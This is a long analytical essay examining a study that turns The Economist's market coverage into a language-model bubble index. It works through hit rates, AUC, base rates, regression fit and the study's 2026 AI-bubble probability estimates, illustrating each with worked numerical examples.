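The crash stories in this research mostly followed market trouble. References to past crashes often increased when share prices fell sharply, and the largest spike in references to 1929 came in October 1987. The stories predicted larger market swings but had no significant link with later returns. This result is not a direct test of bubble warnings, because a magazine that warns of excess while prices are still rising is doing something different.

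### Too many warnings about markets, too few about companies

*Bubble Beliefs*, Robin Greenwood and Christian Stolborg's paper on American shares that soared and then collapsed, seems to suggest the opposite. Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, reports that they examined 5,306 such episodes over 43 years. Fewer than 10 percent of the articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion did not rise even after the price began to fall.

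Professional analysts were no warier. At the peak, according to Powell, they forecast that the average stock in the sample would return 52 percent over the next year, and only 7 percent of them forecast a loss. GameStop, the video-game retailer whose shares soared in 2021, was an exception because journalists called it a bubble at the time. Yahoo in 1999 was more typical. According to klementoninvesting, talk of a bubble in Yahoo increased about a year before the peak, but by the time the shares began to collapse, such talk was only about half as common as in 1997 and 1998.

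The two papers conflict less than they seem to, partly because their methods differ. Greenwood and Stolborg took stocks that had crashed and looked back for warnings. Grotteria and his co-authors compared the warnings in every month with how often the market collapsed. The press can issue many false alarms and still miss many real crashes.

Journalists also take a bigger risk when they doubt a single company than when they doubt the whole market. A journalist who writes that a company is worth a fifth of its price has to dispute its sales forecasts and may lose access to its managers. Exciting companies also have exciting news to report. Yahoo was growing fast in 1999, and a journalist could write an accurate article about its new users and still miss the bubble.

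A language model also detects warnings that a word search would miss, but the study's average is high enough to suggest another difference. Suppose only 10 percent of articles in *The Economist* contained a warning, as in the coverage of boom stocks. Even if each of these treated a collapse as certain and the rest implied no risk, the average would be 10 percent, below the lowest reading in 170 years. So either the magazine warns about markets far more often than journalists warn about single companies, or the model assigns crash risk to articles without an explicit warning, or the average leaves out the calm articles.

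This evidence doesn't establish Powell's conclusion that fewer warnings mean greater danger. All 5,306 episodes ended in a crash, and stocks that soared and kept their gains may have had just as few warnings. Testing the conclusion would require comparing the two groups. Greenwood and Stolborg made that kind of comparison for analysts' forecasts and found that crashes were more likely when analysts were more optimistic. When forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, the chance of a crash rose from 67 to 75 percent.

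That result fits the *Economist* study better than the headline about missing warnings does. Because the bubble index also counts euphoria, it can rise in a boom that hardly anyone is warning about. The press-implied crash probability depends only on warnings, so it will stay low if journalists are as cheerful as they were about Yahoo, and a correction based on its past average can't make up for the missing warnings.

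## Testing unusually intense warnings against past bubbles

Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis compared their index with a list of 22 known bubbles in ten countries. The index was usually higher in the listed months than in the rest, which suggests that *The Economist* wrote about markets differently during bubbles. But values in the two groups overlapped a good deal.

Constant exaggeration does not distort the comparison, because it raises the readings in bubble months and normal months equally. The comparison also covers the whole record, including dull years and booms that ended well.

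### The list and its dates

Journalists have named only four of the 22 bubbles. Techkoll mentions the British railway boom of the 1840s, the dot-com bubble and the housing boom before the 2008 financial crisis. The fourth, the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, appears in a passage of the paper that Wilkins quotes. Journalists have not reported who compiled the list or how the researchers chose the start and end dates.

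The dates matter because every month has to count as either a bubble month or a normal one, and even famous bubbles lack clear start and end dates. According to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*, British investment rose from 5 to 13 percent of GDP between 1844 and 1847, then fell by half. Railway shares, however, had already peaked in the summer of 1845. Dating the bubble by share prices rather than railway construction would end it about two years earlier, and everything the magazine printed in between would count as coverage from normal months instead of bubble months.

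Basco (2025), in *There is an artificial intelligence bubble, and this is what could happen*, dates the dot-com bubble from 1996 to 2000. Someone who thinks American shares were reasonably priced until 1998 would treat strong warnings from 1996 and 1997 as false alarms. The end date matters just as much, because share prices peaked in March 2000 and fell until October 2002, and journalists wrote about the bubble constantly during the fall. If the researchers counted those months as part of the bubble, the index would look more accurate because of articles that came too late to help anyone.

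The savings and loan episode is an odd entry on the list because most people remember it for the lenders' failures rather than the boom that led to them. Savings and loan associations were American lenders that took deposits and made home loans. After Congress loosened their rules in the early 1980s, many financed reckless property projects, and more than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995. A high index during the failures would show only that journalists notice a crisis once it has started.

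It also wasn't mainly a stock market bubble. The S&P 500 rose from about 141 at the end of 1982 to 353 at the end of 1989, despite the crash of 1987. An investor who correctly spotted the excesses in property lending and sold all their shares would have missed one of the best decades of the century. Some of the study's successes may therefore concern property or credit, which makes them less useful to someone who wants to know about shares.

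The railway boom raises a different problem, because a reader in 1845 had almost no earlier coverage to compare with the latest warnings. *The Economist* had first appeared in September 1843, less than two years before railway shares peaked. The researchers can compare the 1845 warnings with coverage from the quieter decades that followed, which readers at the time did not have.

The list of past bubbles may also depend partly on *The Economist*. Historians of Victorian finance read the magazine, and they are more likely to call a boom that its writers denounced a bubble. The index and the list would then agree partly because they share a source. This is less of a worry for the dot-com bubble, which left plenty of other evidence.

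### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is an alarm during a bubble, a miss is a bubble without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm at any other time. In the passage Wilkins quotes, the researchers write that their index "successfully identifies many historical bubble episodes" and give the dot-com bubble, the savings and loan crisis and the housing boom before 2008 as examples. They write "many" rather than "all", so the index presumably missed some. The coverage includes no examples of misses or false alarms.

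The number of bubbles caught depends on how intense warnings must be to count as an alarm. According to the article that Roush excerpts, bubble warnings appeared in every month of the record. If any warning counted as an alarm, the magazine would have caught all 22 bubbles but also raised a false alarm in every normal month. A very high threshold might produce no false alarms but catch only one or two bubbles. A list of successes is therefore weak evidence unless it is reported with the false alarms at the same threshold.

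### What the 74 percent measures

The test's main result is 74 percent, but two press accounts disagree about what that figure means. Techkoll reports that the index was higher during a bubble than during a normal month in 74 percent of comparisons, while 中财网 reports that the index correctly caught the signal in 74 percent of bubble periods.

Techkoll describes an AUC, short for "area under the curve". To calculate it, researchers pair each bubble month with each normal month and find the share of pairs in which the bubble month has the higher reading. Suppose the index stands at 60, 45 and 30 in three bubble months, and at 50, 35, 25 and 20 in four normal ones. The reading of 60 is higher than all four normal readings, 45 is higher than three of them and 30 is higher than two. The bubble month is therefore higher in 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 75 percent. An index that rose and fell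 at random would have an AUC of about 50 percent.

中财网's account describes a hit rate. By itself, that would be a much weaker result, because warnings that appear in 74 percent of bubbles are useless for identifying them if they also appear in 74 percent of normal months.

Techkoll's account fits the arithmetic better. Out of 22 bubbles, 16 hits would be 73 percent and 17 would be 77 percent, so no whole number of hits gives 74. Techkoll also reports 94 percent for the dot-com bubble alone, which cannot be a share of bubbles caught, because a single bubble is either caught or missed. The figures could still be shares of bubble months in which the index was above some threshold, but neither account mentions one. Although Techkoll's report is third-hand, an AUC is the most likely reading, and the calculations below assume it.

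Wilkins gives a third version of the 94 percent figure, as the probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash. That fits poorly with Sputnik's report that the study's main model estimated a 92 percent probability at the peak in 2000. The model could have given 94 percent in some earlier month, but it seems more likely that Wilkins mistook an AUC for a probability.

A score of 74 percent is clearly better than chance, but imprecise. The record contains thousands of months, but months within the same bubble resemble one another, so the test has closer to 22 independent cases. By a standard formula, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 86 percent.

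The dot-com bubble raises the overall score only slightly. If it accounted for a tenth of the bubble months, the other bubbles would average about 72 percent. The index therefore seems to work reasonably well on the less famous bubbles too, unless hindsight from the language model's training data has raised their scores.

### How likely is a bubble when the alarm sounds?

The chance that there is a bubble when the index is high depends on how high the index is and how common bubbles are, so it isn't necessarily 74 percent. An illustration with invented but reasonable assumptions shows how much these two factors matter.

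Suppose the readings in normal months follow a bell curve, and the readings in bubble months follow another of the same width, shifted upwards by *d* standard deviations. The difference between a random bubble reading and a random normal one then has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 74 percent requires *d* to be about 0.91. The typical bubble month is therefore less than one standard deviation above the typical normal month, and the two curves overlap heavily.

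Next, set the alarm so that it sounds in only 5 percent of normal months. This means placing the line 1.645 standard deviations above the normal average. The share of bubble months above the line is

hit rate = Φ(0.91 − 1.645) ≈ 23 percent

If 10 percent of all months are in bubbles, then out of 1,000 months, 100 are in bubbles and 900 are not. The alarm sounds in 23 of the 100 bubble months and 45 of the 900 others. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a bubble from 10 percent to about 34 percent (23 of 68). But about two in three alarms are still false, and there is no alarm in 77 of the 100 bubble months.

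Different settings give different results. The table also includes an AUC of 94 percent, for a bubble as conspicuous as the dot-com one.

| Normal months with an alarm | Bubble months caught, AUC 74% | Chance of a bubble during an alarm, AUC 74% | Bubble months caught, AUC 94% | Chance of a bubble during an alarm, AUC 94% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 53% | 23% | 91% | 34% |
| 5% | 23% | 34% | 71% | 61% |
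| 1% | 8% | 47% | 45% | 83% |

With an AUC of 74 percent, a bubble is still slightly less likely than not after an alarm so strict that it sounds in only one normal month in a hundred. The alarm performs much better in the columns for 94 percent, but investors can't rely on those figures because they can't know in advance whether the present boom, if it is a bubble, is the conspicuous kind.

The base rate of 10 percent is a guess, and the right figure depends on whether the question is about any of the ten countries or one in particular. If each of the 22 bubbles lasted two years and none overlapped, there would have been a bubble somewhere in the ten countries in 528 of the 2,040 months, or 26 percent. The average for a single country would be 2.6 percent. With the 5 percent alarm, the chance of a bubble somewhere is about 62 percent, but the chance of one in a country picked beforehand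 is only about 6 percent, because one alarm covers all ten countries. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler's finding that American bubbles are "extremely rare", which Marginal Revolution quotes, suggests a base rate near the low end of this range for the United States, though they count only booms that a crash later reversed.

When the press warns of a bubble in American technology shares that have tripled, 2.6 percent is too low a starting estimate, because bubbles are more common after prices have soared than in an average month. But some of the index's success may come from those same price rises, since journalists write about them. Anyone who raises the starting estimate because of the price rise and then gives the warning its full weight may count the same evidence twice.

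Real readings may not follow two bell curves either. If extreme readings occur almost only in bubbles, a very intense warning is stronger evidence of a bubble than the table suggests. Sputnik's report contains a claim of this kind.

### Did a crash follow every very high reading?

According to Sputnik, a crash followed whenever the bubble index rose above 40 to 50 percent. If this is right, it matters more to investors than the 74 percent figure, which concerns only whether the index was high during bubbles. Greenwood (2018) and his co-authors point out that Fama, a sceptic about bubbles, defines a bubble as an irrational rise in prices after which investors can expect a steep fall. A signal that had always been followed by a crash would come close to meeting his challenge.

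But Sputnik gives the claim in one sentence and doesn't name or count the crashes. The dot-com bubble must be one of them, since the main model reached 92 percent, and the housing boom may be another. There can't be many more, because the base rate of 5.7 percent implies only about 19 separate collapses in 170 years.

A perfect record is weaker evidence when it is short, because an unreliable signal can produce one by chance. If crashes follow only 55 percent of very high readings in the long run, they will still follow five out of five about one time in 20. If the rate is 74 percent, they will follow ten out of ten about as often.

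The sentence also has no deadline. Collapses occur about once every nine years. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one is about 43 percent in the five years after any given date and about 67 percent in the ten years after. Given enough time, a crash will follow every high reading and every low one.

The threshold is also vague. An investor who sells at 40 percent and one who sells at 50 percent may act years apart, and the use of a range suggests that someone picked it from a chart after seeing where the crashes fell. A threshold chosen for its perfect past record is less likely to keep that record, because its close fit to a handful of old episodes may be partly accidental.

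The test may also be circular. If the researchers fitted their bubble probabilities to the list of past bubbles, the highest probabilities would tend to fall inside those bubbles. Historians mostly list bubbles that ended in crashes, so crashes would follow the highest readings almost automatically. The researchers could avoid this by leaving out one bubble at a time, fitting the model to the other 21, and checking how high the index rises in the one left out, but press accounts don't mention such a check.

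The claim has some value as a description of the past, because the index would be much less useful if it had often passed 50 percent before years of calm. But the claim is not a reason to believe that a crash is certain or even close.

### Early warnings in 1998 and 2005

*The Economist* gave two of its best-known warnings well before prices peaked. In April 1998 it put "America's bubble economy" on its cover, and in June 2005 it called the worldwide rise in house prices the biggest bubble in history. It was right about both American shares and American houses, but a reader who sold immediately had a long and uncomfortable wait before prices fell.

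The table below gives the level of each market at the time of the warning, at the following peak and at the bottom. House prices are from the S&P Case-Shiller national index, which sets January 2000 at 100. The figures leave out dividends, rent and interest.

| Warning and market | At the warning | Peak | Trough | Rise the seller missed | Trough compared with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
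| April 1998, S&P 500 | 1,123 | 1,527 (March 2000) | 777 (October 2002) | 36% | 31% lower |
| April 1998, Nasdaq | about 1,870 | 5,049 (March 2000) | 1,114 (October 2002) | 170% | 40% lower |
| June 2005, American house prices | about 172 | 185 (mid-2006) | 134 (early 2012) | 7% | 22% lower |
| June 2005, S&P 500 | 1,217 | 1,565 (October 2007) | 677 (March 2009) | 29% | 44% lower |

An investor who ignored the magazine's warning in April 1998 and kept $100,000 in the S&P 500 had about $136,000 two years later, but $69,000 by October 2002. Someone who sold at the warning was therefore behind at first and well ahead by October 2002. To gain the full benefit, the seller also had to buy back near the bottom, when newspapers were full of accounting scandals and most people wanted nothing to do with shares. By the end of 2003 the index was at 1,112, almost exactly its level at the time of the warning,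 so a seller who waited until then to buy back would have gained only the difference between the interest on cash and the dividends on shares over almost six years.

For a few months in 1998, selling in response to the April warning looked like a good decision. Russia defaulted on its debt that August, and by the end of the month the S&P 500 was 15 percent below its level at the time of the warning. By late November the index had reached a new high. A researcher would count the warning as correct within six months if a crash were defined as a 15 percent fall, but wrong if the threshold were 20 percent.

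Warnings can also come too early to be useful. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, asked in a speech how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed up asset prices too far. Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* recounts that markets fell briefly and then soared. By July 1997 the Dow Jones index had reached 8,000 and the Nasdaq had passed 1,500. Few people believed the strategist Laszlo Birinyi when he predicted the Nasdaq would reach 2,800 by the end of 1999. It ended that year above 4,000. The Dow had closed at 6,437 on the day of Greenspan's speech, and at the bottom of the slump in October 2002 it was still at about 7,290. Anyone who sold Dow shares on the day of the speech and waited for the bubble to burst had to pay more to buy back in.

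The housing warning of 2005 was better timed, since American house prices rose only another 7 percent before they began to fall about a year later. The economist Paul Krugman published a similar warning in August 2005, less than two months after *The Economist*, and recalls in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) being quite confident of it. But few owners can sell a house as easily as a share. To act on the warning and buy again at the lowest price, they would have had to pay an agent, move their family and rent for six years or more.

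The same warning was less timely for investors in shares. The S&P 500 rose for another 28 months, and losses on mortgages didn't bring it down until 2008. An investor who sold shares because of the article would have missed a gain of 29 percent before being proved right, for roughly the reason the magazine gave.

The magazine's 2005 warning covered many countries, and its accuracy varied among them. Irish house prices later fell by about half. Australian prices slipped a little in 2008 and soon reached new highs, so an Australian who sold a home because of the warning would have regretted it. Measured against a single global index, the warning counts as one hit, even though it was wrong about Australia.

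This helps to explain why people who recognise a bubble often stay invested. Evidence Investor cites research by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, who found that hedge funds, which are free to bet on falling prices, bought technology shares during the dot-com bubble. The website adds that most of them failed to get out before the crash. But Brunnermeier and Nagel themselves found that the managers cut their holdings of individual stocks before those stocks fell, and so avoided much of the damage. To do that, the managers had to judge when other investors were about to stop buying each company's shares, and an index built from a magazine's general coverage of markets offers little help with that.

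## Estimating the returns that follow intense warnings

Grotteria, Monteiro and Yannelis found that shares do worse than usual, on average, after intense warnings. An investor choosing between shares and a savings account for the coming year can use this finding without knowing when a bubble will burst. According to Techkoll, high readings of the bubble index have come before lower returns on the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, over the next 12 to 24 months. 中财网 reports that the bubble index also cuts the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's 12-month return by 11 percent.

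Journalists covering this result haven't reported the effect's size or margin of error, which years the researchers used, or what other variables they took into account. The Nasdaq began in February 1971, so the result can't rest on 170 years of returns. If the researchers stopped in 2013, where the archive ends, they had about 42 years. Articles from the 1840s railway boom can help establish how intense warnings normally are, but not how the Nasdaq performs after intense ones.

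### What an 11 percent cut in error means

Economists usually test a predictor of returns with a regression, which fits a straight line through past data:

rₜ₊₁₂ = α + βzₜ + eₜ₊₁₂

Here zₜ is the bubble index in month *t*, in standard deviations above its usual level, and rₜ₊₁₂ is the Nasdaq's return over the following 12 months. The number α is the forecast return when warnings are at their usual level, and β is the change in that forecast for each extra standard deviation of intensity. The error eₜ₊₁₂ is the actual return minus the forecast. If lower returns follow intense warnings, β is negative.

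Without the bubble index, a sensible forecaster would predict the average return every time. To see how much the index helps, researchers square each forecast's error, so that large misses count for more, and add up the squares. The improvement is called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared errors using the index) / (squared errors using the average)

The 11 percent in 中财网's report is probably a reduction in squared error, which means an R² of 0.11. It could instead be a reduction in the typical size of the error, measured in percentage points. But cutting the typical error by 11 percent would cut the squared error by about 21 percent, for an R² of 0.21, and few predictors of one-year share returns come close to that.

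### What an intense warning does to the forecast

Suppose, for illustration, that the 11 percent refers to squared error and that the Nasdaq returns 12 percent in an average year, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Its actual calendar-year returns from 1972 to 2013, excluding dividends, averaged about 12 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation between the predictor and returns. An R² of 0.11 therefore means a correlation of −0.33, and the slope follows:

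β = −0.33 × 25 ≈ −8.3 percentage points

A reading two standard deviations above normal lowers the forecast return by 16.6 points, from 12 percent to about minus 5 percent. The forecast errors still have a standard deviation of 25 × √0.89, or 23.6 points, only slightly less than the 25 points without the reading. About two-thirds of the time, the return would land between minus 28 and plus 19 percent.

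| Reading | Forecast return | Chance of a gain | Chance of losing 20% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown (average only) | 12% | 68% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation above normal | 4% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 standard deviations above normal | −5% | 42% | 26% |
| 3 standard deviations above normal | −13% | 29% | 38% |

The losses in the table are declines in the market's level from the start to the end of the 12 months, so they are not the same as the study's collapses within six months.

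Even after a warning two standard deviations above normal, the Nasdaq would rise about four times in ten. About 64 percent of the time, an investor who moved into a savings account paying 4 percent would do better than one who stayed in shares. Those odds would be very good over hundreds of independent bets, but an investor would get far fewer. If readings followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of months would be this extreme, or roughly 12 months in 42 years, and all 12 could belong to the same boom.

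The straight line is therefore least reliable when warnings are most intense, which is when investors most want to use it. On a straight line, going from one to two standard deviations above normal lowers the forecast by as much as going from zero to one. In reality, mild worry may not predict returns at all while extreme worry may predict much lower ones, and a dozen similar months are too few to tell.

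### Why the direction matters

Standard theory implies that returns should be higher on average when danger is high, because investors demand a risk premium, which is extra average return for holding something risky. Suppose a share will be worth £110 in a year on average, after allowing for the chance of disaster. Investors who want a 10 percent return will pay £100 for it. If a war scare makes them want 15 percent, the price immediately falls to £95.65, and those who buy at that price will earn 15 percent on average.

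If enthusiasts pay £120 for the same share, they will lose about 8 percent on average, whatever the tone of the newspaper coverage.

If journalists' warnings tracked dangers that investors had already allowed for in prices, higher returns would follow intense warnings. Research on other frightening news has found this pattern. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2023) used a topic model to trace subjects through seven million *New York Times* articles over 160 years, and found that shares tended to return more after heavier discussion of war. Writing about disasters also gives researchers far more data than the disasters themselves do.

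Manela and Moreira (2017) built an index of the volatility implied by newspaper language, going back to the 1890s. In American data since the Second World War, returns were above average after high readings, and coverage of wars and government policy accounted for most of the effect. Higher returns also followed the panic coverage that Mai and Pukthuanthong studied, while lower returns followed talk of stock bubbles in *The Wall Street Journal*. So gloomy journalism in general doesn't explain the *Economist* result.

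Bybee provides more direct evidence of overpricing. He took 120 years of model-generated economic expectations and measured their systematic errors, which he calls sentiment. Among industries whose share prices had soared at some point in the past 100 years, those more exposed to sentiment were more likely to crash and had lower later returns. If investors had understood the greater risk of a crash, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more on average as compensation. They earned less, which suggests they had paid too much.

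Low returns don't always mean that investors made a mistake, though. In good times, people with secure jobs and growing savings may accept a smaller premium for risk, so even sensible prices would lead to below-average returns. But this explanation has a limit, because nobody who dislikes risk should hold shares that they expect to return less than a savings account. If the Nasdaq returned 6 percent on average after intense warnings, either overpricing or a smaller risk premium could be the reason, but an average of minus 5 percent would be hard to explain without overpricing. The size of β, which the press accounts omit, therefore matters as much as its sign.

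The bubble index also counts euphoric language, so the effect may not come from the warnings. In November 2009 the cover of *The Economist* showed the statue of Christ the Redeemer lifting off like a rocket, with the title "Brazil takes off". Five years later Brazil's main share index was lower. If cheerful articles like that one account for most of the effect, excited coverage is more reason to worry than stern editorials are. Running the regression separately for each of the four kinds of language would show which of them the effect comes from.

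### Booms can crash often without returning less

A high risk of a crash doesn't by itself make the average return low. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You examined 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years. But the average return after a boom was not unusually low, because many of the other industries kept rising.

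If 21 industries each lost 40 percent and the other 19 each gained 70 percent, the average would be a gain of about 12 percent. An investor who stayed out of every industry that had doubled would have avoided many crashes but gained nothing on average. The three economists concluded that Fama was right about average returns after steep price rises but wrong to think that crashes were unpredictable.

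They also found that in the booms that crashed, prices tended to be more volatile beforehand and to rise at an accelerating pace, and companies tended to issue more new shares. A price rise alone was a poor guide to returns, but taking some of these details into account improved the predictions.

The language of financial journalism might also help predict returns after a boom. For the *Economist* index to pass this harder test, returns would have to be lower after booms with intense warnings than after booms of the same size without them. Bybee's study comes closest to this comparison, because he starts with industries that had already soared and examines which of them did badly. His result suggests that old news contains information that past prices don't, though his measure may benefit from some hindsight because it uses a language model trained on text about the famous crashes.

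### Forty-two years are fewer than they look

A monthly study of 42 years has about 500 observations, but most of them overlap heavily. The return from January 2000 to January 2001 shares 11 of its 12 months with the return from February 2000 to February 2001. A regression that treats these returns as independent will make its results look far more certain than they are.

In the example above, a formula that ignores the overlap gives a slope of −8.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Counting only 42 separate years widens the margin to about 7.5 points, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to −16. At a reading two standard deviations above normal, the forecast could be anywhere from a gain of 10 percent, an almost ordinary year for the Nasdaq, to a loss of 20 percent.

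Grotteria and his co-authors probably corrected for overlapping returns, as is standard in finance. The best-known correction is named after Whitney Newey and Kenneth West. But such corrections can understate uncertainty when a sample is short, and they don't add more bubbles to the data. Even forty-two is a generous count, because a single boom may keep the index high for several years.

The 24-month result that Techkoll mentions adds little separate evidence, because the longer returns include the shorter ones. When a signal moves slowly, its small monthly effect also accumulates, so an R² of just under 1 percent for monthly returns grows to roughly 11 percent over a year and 20 percent over two, even though the signal is no better.

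Another distortion can make a useless signal look useful. If journalists write more about bubbles as prices rise, their warnings will be near their most intense when prices reach the highest point in the record. Prices after that point are lower by definition, so the regression will tend to find that poor returns follow intense warnings, even if nobody can predict prices. An investor at the time could not have known that the peak had come.

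The economist Robert Stambaugh worked out the size of this bias in 1999. It is larger when the record is short and the signal changes slowly, and both are true of a bubble index tested on the Nasdaq. Researchers can estimate the bias and subtract it, or simulate thousands of markets with unpredictable returns and count how often a slope as steep as theirs appears, but reporters don't mention either check.

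### One bubble could produce the whole result

The Nasdaq rose 86 percent in 1999, then fell 39 percent in 2000, 21 percent in 2001 and 32 percent in 2002. No other episode in its history up to 2013 had both such a boom and such a long collapse. The regression's result therefore depends heavily on exactly when *The Economist*'s coverage peaked.

The table shows the Nasdaq's return in the year after each year-end reading, under different assumptions about which readings were high. The returns exclude dividends.

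| Year-ends with high readings | Average return over the next year | Compound growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 to 2001 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 1998 to 2001 | −2% | −12% |
| 1999 to 2001 | −31% | −31% |
| All year-ends, 1971 to 2012 | 12% | 9% |

For the same bubble, the estimate depends on when the warnings became intense. If they were intense from the end of 1996, as they might have been after Alan Greenspan's remark about "irrational exuberance", the average return after them was only 3 points below normal. If they became intense only at the end of 1999, they look very accurate.

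The two columns of returns also give different results. The 86 percent gain of 1999 and the 39 percent loss of 2000 average to a gain of 23 percent a year, but an investor who held on for both years was up only 13 percent in total, because the loss applied to the larger sum that the gain had produced. Many researchers use logarithms of returns, which reflect compound growth, and by that measure the warnings of 1996 to 2001 look much better as predictions than they do by the simple average. It is unclear from press accounts which measure the study used.

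This single bubble is large enough to account for an 11 percent cut in squared error. If a forecaster predicts the average return for every year from 1972 to 2013, the three years from 2000 to 2002 produce about a fifth of the total squared error. Changing the prediction to minus 5 percent for only those three years reduces the total by 12 percent. Also predicting minus 5 percent for 1999 adds a large error for that year, which shrinks the improvement to between 2 and 3 percent.

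The simplest check is to remove the years around the dot-com bubble and run the regression again. If the slope stays about the same, the result is much more convincing. If it disappears, the study shows only that *The Economist*'s alarm, or excitement, was well timed once. Press accounts don't mention this check either.

One success could also be partly luck. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* that Nasdaq prices may have been reasonable. A young company that might become enormous can be worth a lot even if it is more likely to fail, because a shareholder can lose only the price of the share but can gain without limit. Greater uncertainty about the company's future growth can therefore raise its value. On this view, the Nasdaq fell because investors later learned that profits would be lower than they had reasonably hoped. A regression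 that includes only one such disappointment can't distinguish it from a predictable mistake.

If the index also predicted returns in Tokyo or London, the result would no longer depend on American technology companies. The researchers' list of bubbles covers ten countries, and Japanese shares lost more than half their value between their peak at the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992. Journalists mention only the Nasdaq. It may be the only market the researchers tested, or it may have given the most striking of several results, in which case the 11 percent is probably an overestimate.

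### Forecasting without the answers

An out-of-sample forecast uses only data available before the period being forecast. To forecast 1991, a researcher fits the regression to returns up to the end of 1990, records the forecast, then adds the 1991 data and repeats the process for 1992. The rival forecast for each year is the average return up to that point. The researcher then uses the R² formula given above to compare the squared errors of the two sets of forecasts. This version of R² can be negative, because a bad predictor can do worse than the average.

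An ordinary regression is an easier test to pass. It fits α and β to the whole record, so its squared error on that record can never be larger than that of the plain average, even if the predictor is unrelated to returns. 中财网's phrase about reducing forecast error could describe either kind of test.

Out-of-sample forecasting would have been difficult in the late 1990s. The Nasdaq returned 22, 40 and 86 percent in 1997, 1998 and 1999. If readings were already high at the end of each preceding year, a regression fitted on New Year's Day 2000 would have included three intense warnings followed by large gains, and might well have treated a fourth warning as a good sign. By the start of 2003, its forecasts would have been more cautious, but the Nasdaq then rose 50 percent.

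Data from earlier episodes might have improved the regression's forecasts. The Nasdaq lost more than half its value in 1973 and 1974, and if *The Economist*'s coverage had been intense at the end of 1972, the regression could have had a negative slope by the start of the 1990s. Still, an 11 percent improvement in a true out-of-sample test would be remarkable, so the figure more likely comes from an ordinary regression.

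Other predictors of stock returns have a poor record. In 2008 Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested the best-known ones, including dividend yields, price-earnings ratios and interest rates. They found that most had predicted poorly for about 30 years, and concluded that these predictors would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time. Many had looked impressive in earlier studies that used the whole record at once.

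John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in the same journal that many predictors do beat the average once the forecaster rejects implausible results, such as a forecast that shares will return less than cash. The improvements were small, but large enough to benefit an investor. This rule doesn't suit a bubble index, however, because it would reject the index's most valuable forecasts.

Reporters quote no reply from Grotteria and his co-authors to these statistical objections. According to Techkoll, the researchers say that identifying a bubble differs from predicting when it will burst, but that distinction doesn't show investors how the index would have performed in real time.

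### Whether the warnings add anything to valuation ratios

Journalists can look up a price-earnings ratio as easily as anyone else. Robert Shiller's version compares the share prices of large American companies with their average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. It reached about 44 at the end of 1999, compared with a long-run average of about 17. A columnist who wrote that month that shares were dangerously expensive may have been right, but readers could have learned the same thing from that ratio.

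To find out whether the articles add anything, researchers can put both predictors into the regression:

rₜ₊₁₂ = α + βzₜ + γvₜ + eₜ₊₁₂

Here vₜ is the valuation ratio and γ is its slope. If β stays about the same when the ratio is added to the regression, the press warnings contain information about later returns that the ratio does not. If β shrinks towards zero, the warnings mostly repeat information already in the ratio.

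In an invented example, the bubble index has a correlation of −0.33 with later returns, as before. The valuation ratio, which investors already had, has a correlation of −0.35 with returns and 0.7 with the bubble index, because journalists worry more when shares are expensive. When the regression includes both measures, the effect of the bubble index falls by half, from −8.3 to about −4.2 points per standard deviation. The bubble index has an R² of 11 percent on its own, but adding it to the valuation ratio raises R² by only between 1 and 2 points, from about 12 percent to about 14 percent.

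Language may well contribute more than that for the Nasdaq. Many internet companies of the late 1990s had no earnings, and therefore no meaningful price-earnings ratio, so investors had to judge them by other evidence. A journalist could report that a company with no profits had tripled in value on its first day of trading, or that its customers were mostly other start-ups spending their investors' money. The tone of coverage may also change within months, while a ratio can stay high for years as a boom builds.

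But the index may measure recent price rises instead of valuations, and price rises alone are a poor guide to average returns. A fair test would include the previous two years' returns as well as the valuation ratio. 中财网 and Techkoll don't mention these controls, and without them an investor who already follows share prices can't tell how much of the 11 percent is new information.

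## Interpreting the 97 and 40 percent estimates for September 2026

The study's dynamic factor model put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97 percent, and its two alternative models each put it at about 40 percent. According to Sputnik, the first model had given 92 percent at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, and all three latest estimates are high by historical standards. The 94 percent that Wilkins gives for the dot-com period is probably an AUC, not a probability.

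Reporters haven't published the historical average of any of the models, or the dot-com readings of the two alternatives. Without an average, it is hard to tell how alarming 40 percent is. If a model averages 10 percent, 40 percent means the odds of a bubble are six times their usual level. If it averages 25 percent, the odds have only doubled. Techkoll, citing the Swedish outlet EFN, describes 40 percent as far above the historical average, which fits the first case better.

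So the lower estimates are warnings too. The models all rate the coverage as more like bubble coverage than usual, but they give that resemblance different weight as evidence.

### What a single month's articles can justify

All three models use the same article scores, so the gap must come from how they weight the scores and turn them into a probability. The two bell curves from the test against past bubbles give a simple way to do the second step:

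log-odds(bubble) = log-odds(base rate) + dz − d²/2

Here *z* is the month's reading, in standard deviations above the average for normal months, and *d* is again the distance between the two curves. The last two terms measure how much more common a reading of *z* is in bubbles than outside them. With an assumed base rate of 10 percent and an AUC of 74 percent, *d* is 0.91 and the formula becomes

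log-odds(bubble) = −2.20 + 0.91z − 0.41

A probability of 40 percent requires a reading about 2.4 standard deviations above normal. That is unusual but believable, since about one normal month in 130 and one bubble month in 15 would reach it. (An alarm set near this level had a slightly better record in the earlier table, because the table counted every reading above the line, including more extreme ones.)

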